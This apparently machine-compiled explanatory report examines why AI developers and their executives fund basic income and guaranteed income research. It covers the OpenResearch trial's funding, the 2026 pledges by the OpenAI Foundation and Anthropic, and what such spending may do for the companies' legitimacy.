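# Why AI developers fund basic income research and what it does for their legitimacy

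## What are basic income research and corporate legitimacy?

Basic income research studies what people do when they receive regular cash with no duty to work and no limits on how they spend it. The United States government paid for four large experiments of this kind, the first of which began in 1968. Since 2016, AI developers (the companies that build the leading artificial intelligence models) and some of the people who run them have also funded this research.

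These funders are in an odd position because the technology they sell may take away people's wages. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promises in its charter that artificial general intelligence will benefit all of humanity. It defines such intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a heise online report on the newer principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year, dates the charter to 2018. By 2020 OpenResearch, a nonprofit funded partly by OpenAI and Altman, was choosing people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years.

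Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a statement called *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. The company wrote that if AI delivers even a fraction of its potential, it will probably have acted as a "general substitute for labor", and it pledged $200 million for research trials and evaluations of public policies. It recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance at about 5 percent unemployment, and larger unemployment benefits at 10 percent. It lists basic income, along with publicly owned wealth funds and shared equity, only for unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic also writes that it is not seeking job losses and is working to prevent or minimise them. So it is paying to study remedies for a harm that it hopes to avoid but thinks it may cause. The prospect is also real for AI developers' own staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in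 a separate essay with the same title that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies.

### Which payments the trials test

Much confusion about this research comes from the name. The broadest term is unconditional cash transfer, which covers any payment that recipients may spend freely, whether it comes once or every month. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* defines universal basic income more narrowly, as a universal, unconditional, individual and regular cash payment to all members of a community, so a surgeon and an unemployed cleaner both receive it. Guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it goes to a chosen group, typically people below an income threshold and sometimes others, such as single parents.

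Nearly all the trials test guaranteed income, even when their publicity uses another name. The obvious reason is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to all 100,000 adults in a town would cost $1.2 billion a year, while paying 1,000 of them would cost $12 million. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots across 40 American states and the District of Columbia over the past decade. *Recent Guaranteed-Income Pilots Offer Lessons for Program Design and Implementation* (Rodriguez, Kagawa and colleagues) reviews 105 programmes with a little over 40,000 recipients in total, an average of fewer than 400 each. Just over half of the programmes selected people by income, and 84 percent by where they lived.

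Journalists and officials often call all of this "basic income". The International Monetary Fund, or IMF (2018), complained that the label "universal basic income" was used for short-term payments to selected unemployed people in Finland, payments to adults for 12 years in Kenya and payments to randomly chosen households in California. Of the three, the Kenyan scheme is closest to the universal design. Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It* is presented in its subtitle as a glimpse of how a universal basic income could improve lives, but its leading example, the OpenResearch trial, enrolled people on low incomes. A trial with a thousand recipients scattered over two states cannot detect the changes in wages, rents and prices that could follow if everyone in a country received the money and paid the taxes that fund it.

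The negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman argued for, belongs to the same family of schemes. Under it, the state tops up low earnings instead of taxing them. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, gives the formula as B = G − tY, where B is the benefit, G the guarantee (what a family with no other income gets), Y the family's income and t the rate at which the benefit shrinks as income grows. Typical values in the American experiments were a guarantee at the 1977 poverty line of $6,191 for a family of four and a t of 0.50. With these values, a family that earns $4,000 receives $6,191 − $2,000 = $4,191, which brings its total income to $8,191. The benefit reaches zero at earnings of $12,382.

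A universal payment of G, financed by a flat tax of t on all earnings, would leave that same family with the same $8,191. This equivalence supports the Stanford lab's description of the negative income tax as a cousin of universal basic income. The formula also separates two ways cash may reduce work. G lets a family live on fewer hours of work (the income effect), and t reduces what each extra hour pays (the substitution effect). A trial that pays a flat sum regardless of earnings, without taxing anyone to fund it, captures only the income effect, whereas a national scheme would need the taxes and so would involve both.

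### How a trial measures an effect

A randomised trial assigns people to groups at random. Suppose 1,000 people apply for one. A computer picks 500 of them to receive $1,000 a month; they are the treatment group. The other 500, the control group, receive $50 a month, enough to keep them answering surveys. At the start, 60 percent of each group have a job. A year later, 70 percent of the treatment group (350 people) and 74 percent of the control group (370 people) have a job.

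Employment rose by ten points among recipients, but it rose by fourteen points among people who got next to nothing, perhaps because the local economy was picking up. The effect of the cash is the difference between the groups at the end, 70 percent minus 74 percent, or minus four percentage points. This comparison is valid because a lottery decided who got the money, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured.

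Chance can also put more people who were about to find work anyway into one group, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The usual formula for two groups of this size is 1.96 times the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) + (0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 500). The square root is about 0.028, so the margin is roughly 5.6 points either way. The 95 percent range runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 1.6, so the cash may have had no effect. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the margin would halve to 2.8 points and the whole range would be below zero. "95 percent" means that if researchers reran the lottery many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true effect.

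American officials used this method in four negative income tax experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1968 and 1982. The question that still dominates the field, whether cash makes people work less, took its modern form there. The experiments ran in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural North Carolina and Iowa, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver, with samples ranging from 800 in the rural areas to 4,800 in the two western cities. The economists in charge expected people to work somewhat less and wanted to know how much less. Robins (1985), in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings*, pooled the results and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two weeks of full-time employment a year, wives and single women heading families by about three weeks, and young people by about four. Moffitt noted that most men did not respond at all, and that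 a small number who went without a job, often because they took longer to find the next one, accounted for most of the drop among men. In Gary, where steel layoffs put many people out of work early in the experiment, families with and without the payments went back to work as the local economy recovered, but those with the payments did so more slowly.

Faults in the data limit how far these numbers can be relied on. Most families knew that the payments would stop after three years. Some in Seattle and Denver were promised five years, and they cut their work substantially more, which suggests that short trials understate the response to a permanent scheme. In Gary, single mothers who received payments under-reported their earnings more than the control group did, and Moffitt judged that their true reduction in hours was nearer 9 percent than the 28 percent first measured. *Welfare versus Work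 under a Negative Income Tax* (2021) reanalysed the records and concluded that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle. In Denver, and in a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, it found that single parents who had been on welfare beforehand worked more under the scheme, the reverse of the older finding for single parents.

Even sound data could be interpreted in different ways. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials related to welfare research and experimentation* (1978) gives two interpretations of the New Jersey experiment. The federal welfare department called the changes in labour supply "generally quite small". John Cogan of the Rand Corporation, who looked at white male heads of household, found "a large, statistically significant labor supply withdrawal". The choice of group explains part of the difference. By the department's own estimates, as tabulated by Moffitt,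 white husbands worked 1.9 fewer hours a week than their controls, while Black husbands worked 0.7 more.

Researchers now register a trial in advance by recording in a public registry, before they see any results, which outcomes they will measure, for which groups and by what method. If a trial tracks 20 unrelated outcomes and the cash affects none of them, it still has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5 percent level by luck. Without registration, a researcher could report only that effect. Registration doesn't settle whether an effect of two hours a week is large or small, but it lets outsiders check whether the headline result is the one the researchers set out to find. That check matters more when the sponsor has a stake in the answer.

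### What legitimacy means

A sponsor may gain from a trial whatever the trial finds, and that gain is usually called legitimacy. Most organisation researchers take the concept from the sociologist Mark Suchman, whose *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defined it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions of some society. Legitimacy depends on what people think of an organisation, so an organisation can have more or less of it than it deserves.

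Later writers have changed the definition in two ways. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter that Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" because the word blurs legitimacy with reputation. A company can be unpopular and still strike people as a proper part of society. Hampel and Tracey's *Introducing a Spectrum of Moral Evaluation* objects to "generalized" because particular audiences make these judgments and often disagree. An AI developer might satisfy investors and legislators while warehouse workers think it should not exist. Hampel and Tracey also separate disapproval from a lack of approval, so a company could gain a good deal by moving a hostile audience to indifference.

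In Suchman's classification, pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interest. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that Anthropic would commit 5 percent of its shares, if stockholders approve, to a fund that might distribute money to "specific populations." A person who wants Anthropic to prosper because they expect to receive some of that money grants it pragmatic legitimacy.

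An organisation has moral legitimacy when people judge that it is doing the right thing. A voter who will never receive any of the money, but thinks that a company which foresees layoffs ought to pay for research into remedies, grants an AI developer moral legitimacy. This is the most contestable form of legitimacy, because people judge the same act by different moral standards. *Moral multiplexity* (Reinecke et al.) describes companies that face several conflicting moral schemes at once. Someone who believes that people owe their dignity to their jobs could see a developer's basic income trial as preparing the public for something the firm should not be doing at all.

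An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people find it so familiar that an alternative hardly occurs to them. An AI developer has it with an office manager who renews the company's chatbot subscription each year and never wonders whether firms that build such systems should exist. Deephouse and colleagues illustrate the concept with the old line that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM.

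According to Deephouse and colleagues, legitimacy matters to companies because many customers, workers and officials will deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate, and a company whose legitimacy is disputed has less freedom and is monitored more closely. Researchers have also tested whether legitimacy affects the share price in an initial public offering, which both OpenAI and Anthropic were moving towards in 2026. It is less clear whether a company can build legitimacy deliberately. The school that Suchman called strategic holds that managers can, and its early studies pointed to charitable donations as one way to do it. The institutional school holds that legitimacy comes from society-wide beliefs that no single firm controls. If that school is right, even a very large research grant may do little for the legitimacy of the firm that pays for it.

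Three claims about AI developers' funding of basic income research need to be tested separately, because any one could be true while the others are false. The first is that the funding produces credible evidence, meaning results that a sceptic would accept regardless of who paid and that inform a government about people who lose work to AI. The second is that it influences public policy, by changing either what governments do or which remedies they consider. The third is that it makes the public more willing to accept AI and the companies that build it, whether out of self-interest, moral approval or habit.

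## Who has paid for the research, and how much?

Other donors and two public agencies also helped pay for the trial in Texas and Illinois, which press reports often credit to "Sam Altman" or "OpenAI". The source of the money matters for all three claims. An executive who gives from a private fortune costs the company nothing. A nonprofit tied to a company makes grants that its own board is responsible for. When the company itself spends cash or shares, its shareholders bear the cost. AI developers and their executives have used each of these routes. In 2026 OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic pledged about ten times what private donors are known to have put into that trial, although the pledges cover far more than cash payments.

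### Altman's offer and OpenResearch

Altman made the offer on 27 January 2016 in *Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), as president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. OpenAI, which he had helped to found the month before, had nothing yet to sell. He asked for one researcher to work on the subject full time for five years and proposed to pay a group of Americans over the same period. He admitted that the organisers were "far from experts" and left the design open. One idea was to combine people picked at random with "driven and talented" people from poor backgrounds, which would have made the results hard to apply to anyone else. The researchers who ran the trial did not take it up. Altman called the effect of such payments on the cost of living an important question, but put it outside the project's scope.

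Altman reported in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016) that more than 1,000 people applied for the job, including tenured professors from Oxford, Columbia and Harvard. It went to Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science at the University of Michigan and had studied health and schooling in Nairobi's slums. The project would begin with a short pilot in Oakland, California, to work out how to pay people, collect data and draw a random sample.

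The main trial took four more years to start. IZA World of Labor's *US startup funder to finance universal basic income study* describes the plan as it stood before 2019. The plan already had 1,000 people receiving $1,000 a month and 2,000 receiving $50, but some would be paid for three years and others for five. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024), payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023, so nobody was paid for five years. A five-year group could have tested whether people still cut their work more when they expect longer payments, as families in Seattle and Denver did. Paying even 500 people $1,000 a month for two more years would have cost another $12 million.

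The organisation changed its name before the payments began. OpenResearch's *About us* says it was founded in 2015 as YC Research, took its present name in 2020 and is independent of Y Combinator. Its three board members are Altman, Rhodes and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark. The lab also housed projects unrelated to cash payments, including Dynamicland, where Bret Victor studied new forms of computing. Tax figures in ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc* show that the lab spent $7.3 million in 2017 and that its five best-paid staff were all computing researchers. Its early budgets therefore do not show how much it spent on basic income.

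### Where the trial's money came from

The trial paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 people $50 a month for 36 months, so the payments should have totaled $39.6 million. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* gives a similar figure, "almost $40 million". But The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* reports that the research group distributed $45 million, $5.4 million more than the schedule allows. The same article says 3,000 people received $1,000 a month, which would have cost $108 million, so its payment figures may be unreliable.

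The Decoder lists gifts of $14 million from Altman, $15 million from Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab. OpenAI's nonprofit arm also gave $10.1 million to an Oakland organisation called UBI Charitable, according to Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, a database entry on the nonprofit's grants. These four gifts total $45.6 million, so the $45 million looks like the sum that donors gave, with participants receiving about $6 million less. The difference could have paid for running the programme, though this is an inference from the amounts.

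Sources disagree about OpenAI's share. The University of Toronto credits OpenAI with $24 million of the transfers, through OpenResearch, while Truthout attributes more than $24 million to Altman and OpenAI together. Truthout is very probably right and OpenAI's own part was closer to $10 million, because Altman's $14 million and the OpenAI nonprofit's $10.1 million add up to $24.1 million. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) also counted the two together, at more than $20 million, and specified that OpenAI's money came from its nonprofit arm.

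The trial's nickname, "the Sam Altman study", is only partly accurate, because Altman and the OpenAI nonprofit gave about 53 percent of the $45.6 million. The largest single gift was Dorsey's, and neither Dorsey nor Sijbrandij runs a company that builds leading AI models. For OpenAI's nonprofit, though, the grant was large. It made up 49 percent of the grant money that Impala records for the nonprofit and was about ten times the size of the next-largest grant. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return lists the sponsorship of "a comprehensive basic income study" first among its charitable work since its founding.

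The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman's basic income study* gives a higher total of $60 million, made up of $14 million from Altman and $46 million that he raised. That is plausible if it includes the cost of the research. OpenResearch spent $17.9 million between 2020 and 2023, according to figures that ProPublica extracted from its tax returns, and adding the $39.6 million in scheduled payments brings the total to $57.5 million. This is only a rough check, because the lab may have spent some of the $17.9 million on other projects, and some of the research money may have gone straight to universities.

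The cash did not pass through OpenResearch's accounts. The payment schedule required $13.2 million a year, while the lab spent a total of $3.0 million in 2021, $3.6 million in 2022 and $4.8 million in 2023. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that two nonprofits, one in Texas and one in Illinois, made the payments and treated them as gifts that did not depend on recipients taking part in the research. The lab's tax returns therefore do not show the full cost.

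Those returns show that OpenResearch owed $15.0 million at the end of 2023 and $32,000 at the end of 2024. During 2024 it recorded $18.2 million in contributions and spent $3.8 million, yet its assets fell slightly. Most likely, a lender forgave about $15 million and the lab recorded the forgiven debt as a gift, although a donor may instead have given cash that the lab used to repay the loan. ProPublica's summary does not identify the lender. The lab had carried debts since 2016, and throughout the trial it owed roughly four years' worth of its running costs.

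Public money paid for part of the research. The University of Toronto reports that grants for the design, data collection and analysis included contributions from the US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Vivalt and colleagues acknowledge an NSF grant and unnamed "private donors", but give no amounts. There may also be more private donors than the press accounts suggest. In *Research update* (2023), Tess Cotter, who worked on the study at OpenResearch, described its funders as philanthropists, entrepreneurs, foundations, businesses, "strategic partners" and the two public agencies.

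State governments helped less visibly, by letting participants keep some public benefits. A thousand dollars a month can push a family over the income limit for food aid or health insurance, and part of the donors' money would then have replaced those benefits. Illinois passed a law that let participants keep their food aid, cash welfare, child care assistance, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and help with energy bills. Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. The organisers also excluded people in subsidised housing and people on federal disability benefits, who had the most to lose.

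### Other technology donors

Technology money had reached cash programmes before Altman's payments began, and much of it came from people who do not build AI. Dorsey also gave to Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a network of American mayors who back pilots in their cities. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, co-founded the Economic Security Project. *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (Ludden, 2024) describes the project as an advocate for basic income, so the project's count of American pilots comes from a supporter of the idea. Hughes told Ludden that massive job losses from AI were not much of a worry, so concern about AI can't explain all the technology money in this field.

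Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and another Facebook co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, has given money to GiveDirectly, the charity that runs the 12-year payments in Kenya. Moskovitz does not build AI models, but he was an early investor in Anthropic, so Good Ventures is not entirely an outside donor.

Google, which makes the Gemini models, is the clear case of an AI developer among these donors. It too has supported GiveDirectly. More recently, it funded pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid people roughly $1,300 a month for a year, or about $15,600 each, according to New York Times reporter Eli Tan in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Marketplace doesn't give the number of recipients or Google's total contribution. The monthly payments were higher than OpenResearch's but lasted a third as long.

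Most of the hundreds of local pilots went ahead without money from a technology company. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, trace the pilots' rapid spread to the Covid-19 pandemic, when many cities paid for them with federal American Rescue Plan Act money and private philanthropy. AI developers helped fund an unusually large trial, which gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. That is far more than a city can usually afford, and people cite this trial in most debates about AI and basic income.

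### The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, began giving on a larger scale in 2026. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to community nonprofits for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. By March 2026 it had pledged $1 billion for a wider programme, according to Fortune (2026). An advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had recommended that OpenAI greatly increase its funding for the nonprofit. The Foundation is legally separate from the company, but Inside Philanthropy notes that Altman runs the company and sits on the Foundation's board, which has raised questions about the charity's independence.

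On 27 May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed "an initial $250M" to work on the economy. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, does not explain whether this counts towards the earlier billion. The money will go to outside organisations through grants, open calls and partnerships while the Foundation builds its own team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to lead its work on what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and adapt to AI. The Foundation's undated job advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*, describes the resilience team as small, with many lines of work in progress at once.

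One of the programme's three areas is understanding the shift, for which the Foundation will pay for measurement and forecasting. Siddarth and Zaremba argue that income statistics could miss much of AI's effect if its value reaches people as free digital goods instead of wages. They want agencies around the world to track jobs, pay and the behaviour of firms in more detail. They also want evaluations in poorer countries, where AI might spread skills that are scarce today.

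Supporting the transition means helping workers during the next few years. Options include easier access to unemployment insurance, wage insurance (which replaces part of the lost pay when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job), career advice, and stronger public agencies to deliver these services. Siddarth and Zaremba concede that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed and want to judge programmes by whether people end up with better and steadier work.

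The third area, economic security, is the nearest to basic income. It is meant for a future in which people earn far less from wages. To raise revenue, the Foundation will consider heavier taxes on capital, levies on windfall profits, and public wealth funds (publicly owned investment funds whose returns are shared among citizens). It cites Norway's fund and Alaska's Permanent Fund as models. The Alaskan fund pays nearly all residents a yearly dividend, which Vivalt and colleagues put at $1,606 in 2019, too little to live on. As ways to spend the revenue, Siddarth and Zaremba mention income, capital, public services, jobs programmes and access to computing power.

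They never mention basic income or cash trials by name. A grant for a large guaranteed income trial would fit the programme, but so would one for a computer simulation of the economy or a study of tax law, both of which the Foundation wants to fund. The Foundation has not described the $250 million as a basic income fund.

### Anthropic's research fund

Anthropic pledged $200 million of its own money in June 2026 and published the terms on 22 July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). It had started a smaller programme a year earlier. It found many small grants hard to manage at once, so it decided to make fewer, larger ones. It expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, would go higher for an exceptional project, and won't directly fund anything below $1 million. At $5 million to $30 million each, the fund would pay for about 7 to 40 projects.

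Universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments may apply, but individuals may not apply on their own. The company prefers partners who will publish findings at milestones, reasoning that an early signal may be more useful than a full answer that arrives too late to act on. It also favours pilots that others could expand quickly and is willing to fund unusual ones where randomised trials alone "might only provide incremental evidence".

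Anthropic has five priorities, and unconditional income is one item in one of them. The company wants field experiments that vary how firms introduce AI, including designs that workers help shape. It also wants tests of retraining, job placement and apprenticeships, and raises the idea of a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a programme for job seekers to see whether it still works at scale. Another priority, ownership, includes trials of investment accounts that people would hold before AI produces large gains, and studies of which taxes could pay for dividends. Anthropic would also fund public investment, such as jobs in schools, libraries and community health, and guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed.

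The remaining priority is to modernise income support, which includes cash payments. Anthropic argues that unemployment insurance assumes joblessness is temporary, whereas AI might cause lasting job losses. The company asks for reforms to that insurance, relief for people the insurance does not reach, and longer unconditional income pilots "at livable levels". It wants the pilots to address a world in which income is separated from work for long periods. Besides labour supply and spending, researchers would have to measure wellbeing, family stability, child development, civic participation and how recipients structure their time.

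This is a more demanding trial than any the earlier donors paid for, and the grants may be too small for it. Anthropic does not define a livable level. Suppose it means $2,000 a month for five years, or $120,000 for each recipient. A $30 million grant would then pay for 250 recipients, with nothing left for a control group or surveys. If researchers found other money for 1,000 controls, and 70 percent of recipients and 74 percent of controls had a job, the margin of error on that four-point difference would be about 6.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the Texas and Illinois payment schedule, at $39.6 million, is above the usual range.

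A research team could get around this by combining grants from several funders or by working where the cost of living is low. Anthropic describes the fund as global, although it acknowledges that its agenda leans towards the United States. In a poorer country the same grant could support thousands of people for years, but the results would apply less directly to American office workers who have lost their jobs to AI.

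### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has made the largest and least defined promise. On 18 October 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit*, it committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to a vote of its stockholders. Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The company gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and calls for "bolder approaches" than its $200 million of research. The fund might give to ordinary nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly.

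Nobody outside the company can yet work out how large the fund would become, because the baseline is undisclosed and the rule for additions can be read in two ways. If the company tripled in value and each step were half of the original baseline, it would pass four steps and the fund could reach 13 percent. If each step were instead 50 percent above the last, it would pass only two, and the fund would stop at 9 percent. The additions are also at the board's discretion, so the fund might reach neither figure.

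The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, values the first 5 percent at $48.25 billion, based on the price of the last investment round, which implies a company worth $965 billion. The shares could fall in value, and the fund would have to sell stock or receive dividends before it could spend any of that money. Even at a hundredth of that value, the stake would be worth more than twice the research fund. The site also notes that Anthropic had not announced a date for the stockholder vote or said which class of shares the fund would hold.

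Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee its 5 percent share fund or who would benefit from it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The article adds that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent of the company's shares to public benefit. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as an entity within the company. Anthropic chose a wholly owned limited liability company over a tax-exempt charity because it wanted to be able to switch between forms of giving. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

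American charities must file public tax returns, which is how outsiders can trace OpenAI's $10.1 million to UBI Charitable and the disappearance of OpenResearch's debt. A wholly owned company has no such duty, so unless Anthropic publishes its fund's grants, outsiders would have to piece them together from the recipients' accounts, which would not show direct payments to individuals.

### How much is meant for cash trials

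Neither the OpenAI Foundation in May nor Anthropic in July set aside any of its money for cash trials or named a recipient. Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce their first projects later in 2026, and Anthropic was inviting proposals. The table separates money that has paid for trials from money that might pay for them later.

| Payer | Route | Builds leading AI models? | Sum | Meant for cash trials |
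|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Dorsey | Private gift | No | $15 million | All, for the Texas and Illinois trial |
| Sam Altman | Private gift | Runs a company that does | $14 million | All, for the same trial |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Grant to UBI Charitable | Tied to a company that does | $10.1 million | Probably all, for the same trial |
| Sid Sijbrandij | Private gift | No | $6.5 million | All, for the same trial |
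| NIH and NSF | Public research grants | No | Not stated | Research on the same trial |
| Google | Funding for Bay Area pilots | Yes | Not stated | All |
| OpenAI Foundation | Grants and its own projects | Tied to a company that does | $250 million at first | No sum set aside |
| Anthropic | Research fund | Yes | $200 million | No sum set aside |
| Anthropic | Public Benefit Fund | Yes | 5 percent of shares, if stockholders approve | No sum set aside |

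Repeating the Texas and Illinois trial would cost about $57 million, including research, which is 13 percent of the $450 million that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic have pledged for research and related work. Whether they spend close to that much on cash trials depends on which proposals they choose. Anthropic has asked researchers for such trials, and OpenAI's nonprofit has helped pay for one.

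## Why do they say they fund it, and what else could explain it?

The 2026 pledges are vague about cash partly because the people behind them do not see cash as the main remedy. Sam Altman, who started the Texas and Illinois trial, now prefers giving people a stake in AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would turn to basic income only if demand for human work fell permanently. Elon Musk wants the government to pay people a high income, but there is no sign that he has funded research on it.

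### Altman's move from cash to ownership

In his 2016 call for research, Altman wrote that there was "fairly little data" on how a basic income would work, and that some national version would probably come as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great wealth. He did not mention AI by name, and his other reasons did not depend on new technology. He thought equality of opportunity was impossible without a guaranteed income, and that people would one day find it ridiculous that fear of hunger was used to motivate work. According to Inverse, he told CNBC that eliminating poverty was a "moral imperative".

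Altman wanted to know whether recipients would play video games or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would create more economic value than they received. That last standard is demanding, since someone on $1,000 a month would have to add more than $12,000 of value a year. Business Insider reported that if the Oakland pilot went badly, Y Combinator planned to try other methods in other cities and still prepare for the larger trial. That is a sensible way to treat a pilot, but it suggests Altman was asking how to run a basic income more than whether to have one.

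By 2021 AI was central to his argument. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain value would give it shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive a payment from it in dollars and shares.

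Altman (2021) estimated that a 2.5 percent tax on American companies and land could give each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year. The estimate started from $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, and assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would lower their value by 15 percent. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5 percent of it is $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 per adult. The trial was paying a similar amount at the time, $12,000 a year, but a dividend would rise and fall with the value of companies and land.

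Altman kept to this view. GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript from an AI governance research group, records his answer when asked how to share growth: "Make everybody an owner." He added that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad". William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the idea of spreading ownership but warned that people would avoid such a tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts.

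The dates do not fit well with the idea that the trial's results changed Altman's mind about cash. He proposed shared ownership in a 2021 essay, when the trial's payments had more than two years to run. In May 2024, two months before the researchers published their first results, he floated a "universal basic compute", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. This would give people access to AI's computing power instead of a fixed sum. Altman sits on OpenResearch's board and may have seen early figures, but the 2021 essay already contains most of his later position.

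Altman's enthusiasm did change. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von, "I used to be really excited about things like UBI." He added that he wanted people to have an ownership share in what AI creates. He has not rejected cash entirely. In May 2026 he told The Atlantic that fixed payments alone would not be enough, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026).

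In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 percent of its shares. Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), a Persian-language account of that report, puts the stake at $42.6 billion and adds that Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up the same percentage. The tax he proposed in 2021 would have gone much further. A company that paid it by issuing new shares worth 2.5 percent of its value every year would transfer about 5 percent of its ownership to the public in two years and 22 percent in ten.

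### Amodei's last resort and Musk's federal cheques

In his June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended better statistics on job losses, and incentives for firms to keep their staff and for workers to change jobs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, such as basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains (the profit from selling investments) could pay for it. He thinks people's need for purpose ultimately matters more than their need for income, and that policy can do little about the need for purpose except buy time.

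Altman's and Amodei's arguments lead to different timetables. Altman's 2016 argument supports paying people now, because poverty already exists, while Amodei's supports studying payments now and starting them only once it is clear that the jobs are not coming back.

Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, has long expected basic income to become inevitable as machines take over jobs. In a post on 17 April, he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques (Washington Times, 2026). Handing out new money normally raises prices if the supply of goods stays the same, but Musk argued that AI and robots would increase the supply of goods so much faster than the supply of money that prices would not rise.

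Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has advocated basic income for decades, thinks this is possible but too hopeful to rely on every year. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he argues that a government would at some point have to tax richer people to keep prices down, which Musk left out. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepts that AI will push prices down but denies that this makes a universal income wise. Musk has offered little detail that would answer either critic. Fortune (2026) noted that he promised "abundance for all" at Davos in January but said little about how the payments would work.

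Musk is a useful comparison because he makes much the same prediction about jobs as the funders do but has no known spending on basic income research. The Musk Foundation gave away just over $1 billion between 2020 and 2024, according to the yearly totals in Grantable's *Musk Foundation*, a profile drawn from tax filings. Its stated priorities are renewable energy, space exploration, research on children's health, science education and safe AI. In 2024, 79 percent of its money went to schools, and none of its ten largest grants mentions basic income. The profile does not list every grant, and $35 million went to Fidelity Charitable, which passes donors' money on to other charities, so the foundation could have made a small gift to basic income research that the profile doesn't show.

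### Five explanations for the money

The simplest explanation is that the funders mean what they say. Someone who expects AI to replace a lot of work, and can afford to fund research, would want to learn how people fare on cash payments before they need them. Almost eight years passed between Altman's offer and the trial's last payment, so a government that waited for mass unemployment before commissioning a study would get its answer too late.

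Funders may also be protecting themselves against unrest or harsh regulation. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes America's billionaires as "anxious to defuse a populist revolt". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei gave other rich people what he called "a pragmatic argument" for higher taxes on AI wealth. He warned that if they opposed a good version of these taxes, they would get one "designed by a mob".

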